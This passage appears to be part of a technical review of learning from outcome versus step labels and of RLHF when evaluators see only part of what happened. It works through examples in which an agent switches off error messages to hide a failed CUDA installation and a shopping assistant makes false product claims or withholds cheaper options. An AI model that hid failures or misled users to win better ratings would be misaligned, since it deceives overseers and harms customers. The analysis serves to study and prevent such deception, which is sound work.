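Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, build such pessimism into an algorithm called OPAC, short for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic. Its *critic* estimates how good actions are, and its *actor* changes the policy accordingly. For a current policy $\pi$, the critic picks a value function $f$ and a reward function $r$ by means of three losses, all of them averages over the records. Two are versions of $L_{\text{Bellman}}$ and $L_{\text{total}}$ from the online algorithm of Chen and colleagues, which check the value function against the rewards and the rewards against the scores. In $L_{\text{Bellman}}$, the value of the next state is now an average over the actions that $\pi$ would take, not the value of the best action. The third loss is new:

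$$L_{\text{policy}}=\sum_{h}\mathbb E\bigl[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr],$$

where $f_h(s_h,\pi)$ is the average of $f_h$ over the actions of $\pi$.

$L_{\text{policy}}$ measures how much better the current policy's actions are than the recorded ones, according to $f$. If $f$ is the true value function of $\pi$, this equals $V_\pi-V_\mu$. The critic minimises $L_{\text{policy}}+\beta L_{\text{Bellman}}+\beta L_{\text{total}}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the data. It therefore chooses the least favourable estimate of the current policy that still fits the records. Chen and colleagues' learner uses the most favourable estimate because it can test that estimate in the next episode.

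Suppose 990 records contain recommendation B, with an average score of 0.8, and 10 contain recommendation A, with an average of 0.9. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true average for A could plausibly lie between 0.6 and 1.2, and the true average for B between 0.77 and 0.83. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of these ranges, 0.6 and 0.77, and keeps recommending B.

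The actor then multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(f_h(s,a)/\eta)$ and rescales, with $\eta$ controlling the size of the change. After $K$ rounds, the final policy picks one of the $K$ policies at random for each episode. If $K$ is at least $n$, its loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}},\qquad\text{so about}\quad n=\frac{H^4\,C(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

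records are enough, up to logarithms. The scores may be noisy, provided that they are right on average and lie between 0 and $H$. The theorem also assumes realizability for rewards and values, and completeness for every combination of a candidate policy, reward function and value function. Small violations add further error terms.

Ren and Xie's higher power of $H$ can't be compared directly with the $H^3$ of Jia and colleagues, because the two papers scale rewards differently. Jia and colleagues cap the total reward at 1, as Chen and colleagues do, while Ren and Xie cap the reward for each step at 1, so the total can reach $H$. An error of $\varepsilon=1$ on a scale of 0 to 10 is equivalent to an error of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. With the total rescaled to at most 1, Ren and Xie's bound becomes $H^2C/\varepsilon^2$. For $H=10$, $C=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it gives 20,000 records, compared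 with 200,000 for the bound of Jia and colleagues.

### What it costs to have only one label

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order $H^2/\sqrt n$, even with $C\le2$, so the learner can need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ records. For process feedback, they cite an information-theoretic lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ by Xie and co-authors. For the example with $H=10$, $C=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, multiplying both rates by $C$ gives 20,000 records with outcome feedback and 2,000 with process feedback, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second figure comes from a lower bound, so by itself it doesn't prove that 2,000 records are enough.

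The outcome bound comes from a simple problem. Each step has one state and two actions, and both actions lead to the same next state. One action has a reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The recorded policy chooses between them with equal probability at every step. Each episode gets a single label, which is $H$ with probability equal to the episode's total reward divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't need to learn the transitions, and the data has no gaps in coverage.

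The learner can compare the two actions at one step by averaging the labels of the records with each action, about $n/2$ records per action. A label that is 0 or $H$ with roughly equal probability has a standard deviation of about $H/2$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $H/\sqrt n$. The true difference is $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is no larger than the standard error, the learner will choose wrongly at a sizeable share of the $H$ steps and lose $\Delta$ each time. When $\Delta$ is close to the standard error, the total loss is of order $H\times H/\sqrt n=H^2/\sqrt n$.

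Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one label. The same calculation with other kinds of feedback shows how much depends on the form of the label:

| Feedback in this problem | Standard deviation | Records needed | $H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes or no per episode, worth $H$ or 0 | $H/2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |
| The number of steps that went well | $\sqrt H/2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 |
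| A yes or no for every step | $1/2$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 |

Adding up ten noisy step results increases the data needed by a factor of $H$, because the noise of the other nine steps obscures the effect of the tenth. Reducing the count to a single yes or no adds another factor of $H$. Step labels therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of $H^2$ in this problem, more than comparing the two general bounds suggests. The $H^3$ bound for process feedback must come from harder problems. A shop that can't afford step labels could still gain a lot by asking buyers how many of their questions the assistant answered well.

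The theorem supports the growth rate of the loss better than it supports any particular value. The constant in front of $H^2/\sqrt n$ is 1/1,024, and the proof requires episodes of at least 23 steps and at least $64H^2$ records. The largest loss that the theorem guarantees is therefore $H/8{,}192$, or about 0.01% of the maximum total.

The match between the two bounds also depends on ignoring the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which the upper bound hides. In the hard problem, either action could be the better one at each step, so there are $2^H$ candidates and the logarithm is about $0.69H$. Including this factor raises the guarantee for OPAC to order $H^5/\varepsilon^2$. Comparing averages step by step achieves $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in this problem, so the gap comes from the upper bound.

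### When every step has to succeed

So far the outcome was a sum, and a good step raised it whatever happened elsewhere. A mathematical proof is different, because one wrong step makes it invalid. Ren and Xie call this the *all-success* objective. Each step reward is 0 or 1, and the outcome is their product:

$$R(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s_h,a_h).$$

Take the same chain of two-action steps, and suppose that exactly one action at each step succeeds. The best policy then always has an outcome of 1. The recorded policy again tosses coins, so $C$ is still 2. Ren and Xie prove that, in the worst case, the expected gap between the best policy and any learner's policy is at least

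$$\tfrac14\bigl(1-n\cdot2^{1-H}\bigr).$$

For $H=20$ and $n=100{,}000$, this is about 0.20. The learner needs more than 262,144 records to get the gap below 1/8, and this number doubles with each additional step.

The problem resembles a combination lock that doesn't show how many digits are right. A random sequence of 20 actions succeeds about once in a million attempts, so there is a 91% chance that none of the 100,000 records is a success. In that case, the learner has only zeros, each of which rules out one combination. If every combination is equally likely to be the right one, the expected gap is about 0.91, well above the proven minimum. With a label for each step, a single record would be enough, because it would show whether each action was right.

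The size of this barrier depends on how good the recorded policy already is. The table assumes 20 steps and a recorded policy that picks the right action with the same probability at each:

| Right action at each step | Successes expected in 100,000 records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 1,153 |
| 95% | 35,849 |

In this simple chain, one successful episode reveals the full combination. Outcome labels are therefore adequate if the old policy sometimes succeeded, but nearly useless if the recorded attempts were random.

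### Two ways to lose information

Between a sum and a product lie many other rules for combining step rewards into an outcome. Ren and Xie describe how hard a rule $\sigma$ is with two coefficients. For two candidate reward functions $r$ and $r'$, the *reward process coefficient* compares the difference between their step rewards with the difference between their outcomes:

$$\kappa_\mu(\sigma)=\sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[(r_h-r'_h)^2\bigr]}{\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2\bigr]}.$$

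A large $\kappa$ means that clearly different step rewards can produce almost the same recorded outcomes, which makes them hard to tell apart from the data. In the hard problem for sums, $\kappa$ is 1. For the combination lock, it is $H\cdot2^{H-1}$, or about 10 million for 20 steps, because two different combinations give the same outcome on all but two of the roughly one million possible sequences.

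The *Bellman inverse coefficient* concerns planning. Let $T^\pi_r f$ be the value that one obtains by combining the reward of the current step with the estimated value $f$ of the rest of the episode under policy $\pi$. Then

$$\chi_\mu(\sigma)=\sup_{\pi,f,\,r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[(r_h-r'_h)^2\bigr]}{\sum_h\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[((T^\pi_r f)_h-(T^\pi_{r'} f)_h)^2\bigr]}.$$

A large $\chi$ means that differences in step rewards shrink when the learner computes values. For sums, $\chi$ is always 1 because the reward enters the value unchanged. In a product, the value is the reward times the probability that the remaining steps succeed. If that probability is 0.1, a difference of 1 between two step rewards becomes a difference of 0.1 in value, so the squared difference in reward is 100 times the squared difference in value.

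A generalised version of OPAC has a loss of at most order

$$V_{\max}^2L\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa H^2C(\pi^*)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\chi H^4}{n}}\right),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible outcome and $L$ limits how sharply the rule reacts to a step reward. The number of records needed is thus proportional to $\kappa$ or $\chi$, whichever term dominates. The learner must know the rule in advance, and the outcome must depend linearly on the result of the remaining steps. This excludes, for example, an outcome that equals the best single step.

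$\kappa$ can also be too strict. For sums, it is infinite if two candidates differ only by a constant moved from one step to another. This is the same harmless ambiguity that occurs in online learning. Ren and Xie's separate theorem for sums doesn't use $\kappa$. A large $\kappa$ therefore suggests that step rewards are hard to recover, but it doesn't prove that a good policy is hard to find.

### When to pay for step labels

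For sums of step scores, the comparison of 20,000 records with 2,000 counts episodes, but a shop pays per label. Labeling each of ten steps in 2,000 conversations takes 20,000 labels, the same number as giving one label to each of 20,000 conversations. If every label costs the same and old conversations are plentiful, step labels save nothing at these rates. They are worth buying when episodes are scarce, as in a medical trial, where each additional episode requires another patient. A shop with 200 shoppers a day needs 100 days to collect 20,000 conversations and ten days to collect 2,000.

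Two quantities that are equal "up to polynomial factors" can therefore still differ greatly. An additional factor of $H$ turns ten days into 100 days when an episode has ten steps, and into almost three years when it has 100 steps, if the starting figure is still ten days.

The argument for step labels is much stronger when all steps must succeed and the archive contains few successes. Step labels then remove the problem that $\kappa$ measures, although a large $\chi$ can still make planning difficult. They don't fix poor coverage. If the old assistant never asked shoppers what they needed, labelling each of its answers won't show how well asking would have worked.

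Experiments with mathematical problems have found that step labels help. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Lightman and co-authors trained a verifier to assess candidate solutions, once with automatic checks of the final answer and once with human checks of every reasoning step. The step checks improved performance by about 8%. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps probably come from limitations of the algorithms, since their theorem rules out a large statistical difference. A statistical cause is at least as plausible, because the theorem permits polynomial factors, Ren and Xie show that one such factor is real for sums, and a solution with several necessary steps is closer to a product than a sum.

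If the learner can restart an episode from the middle, outcome labels can also replace human step labels. The learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, lets a fixed policy $\mu$ finish the episode several times, and averages the final scores to estimate $Q^\mu(s,a)$. Subtracting $V_\mu(s)$, the average score when $\mu$ acts from $s$ onward, gives the *advantage*, $A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V_\mu(s)$. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages are valid step rewards for any $\mu$, because a policy's expected sum of advantages equals its value minus the value of $\mu$. Using $Q^\mu$ itself as the step reward can lead to the wrong policy.

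For example, suppose that recommending a television immediately scores 0.6 regardless of what follows. Asking about the user's needs first scores 0.7 if the best second answer follows, but only 0.3 on average with the old assistant, which usually gives a worse one. The old assistant chooses each opening half the time, so its average score is 0.45.

| First answer, then the best second answer | True score | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of advantages |
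|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends at once | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Asks about needs | 0.7 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | −0.15 + 0.4 = 0.25 |

The sum of $Q^\mu$ favours the worse opening because it counts the old assistant's poor follow-up against the better opening. This method needs several continuations of the same conversation, and an archive records only one. When outcomes are yes-or-no, estimating one average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 25 continuations. These are easy to generate for a mathematical problem with an automatic check, but a shop would have to simulate its customers.

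The theory also assumes that process feedback equals the true step rewards plus random noise, but step labels given before the television arrives are predictions.

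## Judgments given before the outcome is known

A shopper who rates an answer before the television arrives has to rely on a belief about the set, for example that it plays 3D films. Evaluators also have to rely on beliefs when they judge a past event they couldn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns from evaluators who see only part of what happened.

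In their model, the evaluator of a trajectory $\tau$ sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a log file, and several trajectories can produce the same observation. The evaluator forms a belief $B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))$, the probability that the trajectory was really $\tau'$, and judges by the expected return under this belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid O(\tau))\,G(\tau').$$

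Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the true return $G$. Ordinary RLHF fits the labels as if they were based on $G$, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. It then searches for the policy with the highest apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)]$ rather than the highest true value $J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[G(\tau)]$.

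### An installation log

In one of their examples, a software agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also switch off error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure this way subtracts another point.

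The log of a hidden failure looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped after the drivers. Let $q$ be the evaluator's probability, given this log, that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator's expected value for the log is then $(1-q)\times1+q\times(-5)=1-6q$. The table shows two cases, one with a trusting evaluator and a fairly easy installation, and the other with a suspicious evaluator and a hard installation.

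| After the drivers, the agent | True value, 50% succeed | Apparent value, $q=0.5$ | True value, 10% succeed | Apparent value, $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting evaluator, RLHF selects a policy that hides errors, because a hidden failure appears to be worth −2 and a visible one −4. This changes only if $q$ exceeds 5/6. With the suspicious evaluator, the best policy is to stop, but stopping looks to the evaluator like a hidden failure. RLHF instead selects an attempt that fails nine times in ten, because the evaluator can then see from the log that the agent hid nothing.

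Being more or less suspicious wouldn't help in the hard case, because hiding errors always appears better than stopping. It produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error for a trajectory. The overestimation error is $\max(0,G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ and the underestimation error is $\max(0,G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

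- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher apparent value, and
- *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^-$ but a lower true value, so that it corrects the evaluator's doubts at too high a price.

Neither definition requires any intent on the part of the agent.

Their theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$. Compared with a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because $J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-$ for every policy. The RLHF policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so its difference is larger, which requires a higher $\bar E^+$, a lower $\bar E^-$ or both. In the example, hiding errors raises $\bar E^+$ from 0 to 1.5, and the pointless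 attempt lowers $\bar E^-$ from 5.4 to 0.

The theorem doesn't limit how much value is lost. It also treats the evaluator's belief as fixed, whatever the agent does. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would judge it correctly on average. Someone who knew that the agent always tries CUDA with error messages off would take the silent log as proof of failure, and the policy's apparent value would drop from 4.5 to its true value of 3. But training changes the policy after the evaluators have formed their beliefs.

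### When the learner can recover the true return

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF uses the wrong model of the evaluator. Suppose instead that the learner knows $B$ exactly. Let $\mathbf B G$ be the list of expected returns that the evaluator assigns to the possible observations. The comparisons determine $\mathbf B G$ up to a constant. Lang and colleagues define the *ambiguity* as the set of functions $G'$ that are sums of step rewards and satisfy $\mathbf B G'=0$. They prove that the comparisons also determine $G$ up to a constant if and only if the ambiguity contains only zero.

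In the CUDA example, the ambiguity is dangerous. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A value of 10 for each fits the feedback, but so does a value of 0 with messages on and 20 with messages off. If half of all attempts succeed, the second pair of values makes hiding errors worth 8 and keeping a normal log worth −1.5.

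In another example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a Python library. The log shows failures but normally doesn't show a successful NumPy installation, so an empty log means either success or no attempt. Because step rewards add up, the learner can work out the value of not trying from the other logs. Suppose not trying is worth 1, and an evaluator who sees an empty log gives success a probability of 10%. If the empty log appears to the evaluator to be worth 1.5, success must be worth 6, since $0.9\times1+0.1\times6=1.5$, and no ambiguity remains.

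Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the optimal policy, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return if there is no ambiguity.

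In practice, nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the properties that people care about:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_k \lambda_k(\tau)\,w_k,\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\,w_k .$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the extent to which feature $k$ is present, $\epsilon_k$ is the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present, and $w_k$ is the feature's value. The learner is given $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ and has to find $w$.

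Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which evaluators thought that a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. Suppose the features are "ball held" and "hand near the ball". The evaluators believe the misleading video has features $(1,1)$ and give it a score of 5. They believe a second video, filmed from an angle that shows the gap, has features $(0,1)$ and give it 1. Holding the ball is then worth 4 and being near it 1. Since the hand in the misleading video was only near the ball, the learner can correct that video's score from 5 to 1. Without the second video, the learner could infer only that the two values add up to 5, and being near the ball might be worth as much as holding it.

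Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity remains. If any values $w$ are possible, this holds exactly when the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of believed features. They also show that an approximate belief model can replace the true one if it is complete and can express whatever the true one can. They propose building such models from large AI models, but the work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

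### Judging a clip by what could follow it

Evaluators of robots and cars often compare short clips, called *segments*, that end before the episode does. The standard *partial-return model* assumes that people compare the sums of the rewards within the segments. The *regret model* of Knox and co-authors assumes instead that people judge how far each action falls short of optimal behaviour. It scores a segment by the sum of its advantages relative to an optimal policy, $\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$. Each term is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. If transitions are certain and there is no discounting, the sum simplifies to the following, with $V^*(s)$ as the value of state $s$ under optimal behaviour:

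$$\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}}).$$

The regret model thus adds a forecast to the partial return, namely what an optimal agent would still earn after the clip ends.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if training produces an imperfect one, a preference for the cliff road can lead to a crash, even if the car in the clip drove it safely. Their *belief-based model* therefore replaces $A^*$ with $A^{\pi_b}$, where $\pi_b$ is the policy the labeller expects the agent to follow.

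They also describe a simple choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a risky one that leads to another decision, at which the agent can win or lose. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1, and both clips end before the second decision. The three models then predict different labels:

| Model of the labeller | Risky score minus safe score | Probability of preferring the risky clip |
|---|---|---|
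| Partial return | 0 | 50% |
| Regret | 1 | 73% |
| Belief that the agent wins 40% of the time | −0.2 | 45% |

If the trained agent does win only 40% of the time, the regret model leads to the wrong label.

### The cost of misjudging the agent

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one whose labels, for a given set of comparisons, lead to the best policy that training can produce. Suppose a labeller's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$. They prove that

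$$J(\text{trained policy})\ge J(\text{best trainable policy})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is at most 10, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. An error too small to change which action the labeller ranks first causes no loss. The theorem assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps, a table with a separate entry for each state, and training that follows every label. The proof also treats the ideal belief as the true action values of the best trainable policy, although the definition allows other beliefs that lead to the same labels.

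When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues replace $\delta$ with the largest one, which seems to understate the possible loss. Suppose the best action is worth 0.15 more than another, and the labeller underrates the best one by 0.1 and overrates the other by 0.1. The labeller then prefers the worse action, and an agent that faces this choice at every step loses $0.15/(1-\gamma)$, more than the claimed maximum of $0.1/(1-\gamma)$. Using twice the largest error would fix the bound.

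The simulations use a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent takes a random action with a fixed probability, and the simulated labeller may be wrong about this probability. The table shows the average returns after training.

| Labeller's assumed rate of random actions | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
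| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result at three of the four true rates. At a rate of 0.1, it was better to assume a perfect agent. Returns also didn't fall steadily as beliefs moved further from the truth. When the true rate was 0.5, assuming a rate of 0.1 was worse than assuming 0. The results support the idea that labellers shouldn't always assume an optimal agent, but they don't show that a more accurate belief is always better.

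### Can a video change people's labels?

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their labels. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car drove faster and had less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 per group.

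Participants who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more than participants who had seen good driving did ($p=0.015$ after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes makes the more cautious choices about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

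The videos may have made people more careful about driving in general, without changing what they thought of this car. But participants who had seen the crashes described the car's skills less favourably in written comments, which is some evidence against this explanation. The study didn't train a car on the labels, so it doesn't show that better-informed labellers lead to a car that drives better. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, because a selection of its best moments would bias the labels.

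### Ratings two days later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels from a single session miss delayed outcomes such as regret. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried to capture some of these outcomes by asking people to rate the same conversation twice. Eight participants used a browser extension for two weeks while using chatbots as usual. The extension prompted participants to rate a conversation after it took place, if it was on one of nine topics such as shopping or travel, and again when they opened an email that resembled it. The extension recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

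| Rating | Went up | Went down | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On balance, every measure worsened, but only the change in trust was significant at the 5% level. A standard correction for five tests would require a $p$-value below 0.01, and none of the changes met that threshold.

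The 71 pairs also come from only eight people. If 29 independent ratings had all gone down, the $p$-value for clarity would be far below 0.001. The same test gives the reported value of 0.068 for four people whose ratings all changed in the same direction, so the tests probably compared participants, not conversations.

The study shows that researchers can collect such paired ratings and that some people change their minds within two days. It is too small to estimate how often this happens among chatbot users. It also can't show that the later ratings are more accurate, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't measure outcomes, and an email doesn't prove that the participant acted on the advice. Being asked again may have made people more critical.

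One participant told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. The policy was apparently already out of date when the participant talked to the chatbot, so the first rating was wrong about a fact the participant hadn't checked. A poor rating for a recipe that turns out badly instead reflects an event that hadn't happened at the time of the first rating.

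### Hidden facts and future events

The definitions of Lang and colleagues allow the hidden event to lie in the future. If the trajectory continues until the shopper has tried the television, but the observation ends at the checkout, then the belief $B$ contains a forecast, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value the shopper expects. The theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification still holds, because its proof uses only the difference between apparent and true value.

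The result on recovering the return also applies here. Suppose the learner knows that one shopper is certain that a set plays 3D films, while another gives the same set an 80% chance. If their comparisons show that the second shopper expects 0.4 less from it, a set that plays 3D films must be worth $0.4/0.2=2$ more than one that doesn't. The learner can infer this difference even though neither shopper has experienced the disappointment of a set that doesn't play them. This works only if both shoppers have the same tastes and the experience doesn't change those tastes.

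However, the two cases differ in what the learner can do with this value. An installation agent has a record of what happened on the computer, so once it knows the true return function, it can score a hidden failure correctly. At the checkout, no record of the delivery exists yet, so the learner has to wait for one or predict the outcome with a world model.

Giving evaluators more information helps only when the facts they lack already exist but are hidden from them. Complete logs would solve the CUDA problem, but no log available at checkout can record a delivery that hasn't happened yet. Liang and colleagues therefore show evaluators simulated outcomes instead.

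The term "deceptive inflation" also fits forecasts less well. Suppose one answer always gives a benefit of 0.5, while another gives 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise. Shoppers who know these odds will correctly value the second answer at 0.6. In the 40% of cases where the benefit is 0, they have overestimated it by 0.6, so $\bar E^+$ is 0.24, compared with 0 for the first answer. The second answer therefore meets the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the first, although it is better on average and nobody was misled.

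Dandekar and colleagues designed their bound for forecasts of the agent's behaviour, but the proof doesn't depend on why the labeller misjudges an action. The bound therefore also covers a false belief about a product, as long as the labeller knows the current state and hasn't misread what has already happened. Even then, it offers little protection for the misled shopper. A shopper who expects a benefit of 1 from Television C and gets −1 has made an error of $\delta=2$, which is as large as the whole range of scores.

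## Showing evaluators simulated outcomes first

The misled shopper could judge the conversation accurately three weeks later, but by then the assistant would have advised thousands of other people. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome instead of waiting for it. In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a world model predicts what follows from the purchase, and the evaluator sees this prediction before judging the conversation. The evaluator then doesn't have to guess whether Television C plays 3D films. The evaluator still gives one label to the whole conversation, so the method doesn't address credit assignment.

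### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues split an episode into the conversation and an *acting phase*, in which the user makes decisions such as a purchase. Let $s$ be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user can't see. Let $z$ be the user's internal state at that moment, which contains the user's beliefs and possibly also mood or attention. With steps counted from the end of the conversation, the user's *utility* over the next $N$ steps is

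$$U_N=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t;\theta),$$

where $a_t$ is what the user does at step $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the user's preferences, which the assistant doesn't know. Write $EU(s,z)$ for the expected utility of a user with internal state $z$ when the world is really in state $s$. The internal state matters because it determines how the user acts.

The *foresight value* and the *hindsight value* of a conversation are two averages of this quantity:

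$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim W}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr].$$

Here $b(\cdot\mid z)$ is the user's belief about the world and $W$ is the world model's belief. The assistant's words can change $b$, but they can't change $W$ if the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input. If the world model is a language model, this means leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

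Suppose the world model's only information about 3D on Television C is that the shop's table doesn't specify it, and the model assigns a 40% chance that C plays 3D films. An honest answer leaves the shopper with the same estimate, and the shopper buys B. After the false claim, the shopper is certain that C plays 3D films and buys it. As before, if C plays 3D films, C scores 1 and B scores 0.65. If it doesn't, C scores −1 and B scores 1.

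| Answer | Purchase | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | C | 1 | $0.4\times1+0.6\times(-1)=-0.2$ |
| Honest answer | B | $0.4\times0.65+0.6\times1=0.86$ | 0.86 |

The false claim has the higher foresight value but a much lower hindsight value. An evaluator sees one simulated delivery at a time, not the average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the evaluator prefers the false claim 31% of the time over many simulated deliveries, compared with 53% when judging by foresight.

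### How a simulated delivery becomes a label

In the simulated shop, a large language model plays the customer. The procedure is as follows:

1. The customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, has a requirement, such as 3D films, and talks to the assistant about three products. The assistant is a smaller model, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B.
2. The customer has a second conversation, about the same requirement, with another shop's chatbot.
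3. After each conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.
4. The world model supplies the outcome of each purchase, for example that the television doesn't play 3D films.
5. The customer says which shop gave the more satisfactory service.
6. These comparisons train the assistant in the same way as in ordinary RLHF.

The comparison method, which Liang and colleagues call immediate feedback, leaves out step 4. In the general form of the algorithm, step 4 can include many further actions and events. The published pseudocode draws these actions from the assistant's policy, which appears to be a mistake, because the user takes them in the definitions.

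Liang and colleagues test *partial hindsight*, in which the customer learns about the product they bought, and *oracle hindsight*, in which the customer gets all the outcome information. Partial hindsight is closer to real shopping, where buyers rarely find out how the other products would have worked for them.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight can still encourage an assistant to withhold information about prices. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The machines at $950 and $770 both had them, and the table had no rack information for the third, at $584. An assistant trained with partial hindsight named only the $950 machine as suitable, and the customer bought it. The purchase scores $770/950\approx0.81$, but a customer who learns only that the racks are adjustable has no reason to complain.

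### What the theorem says

The mathematical case for the method is a lemma and a theorem about evaluators who see further into the future. The lemma compares the utility over $N$ steps with the utility $U$ over an unlimited future. If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the rewards after step $N$ add up to at least $r_{\min}$ and at most $r_{\max}$ times

$$\gamma^{N+1}+\gamma^{N+2}+\dots=\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

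The parts that the evaluator doesn't see can therefore differ between two assistants by at most

$$\varepsilon_N=\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

So if one assistant leads another by some amount over $N$ steps, its lead over the whole future is within $\varepsilon_N$ of that amount.

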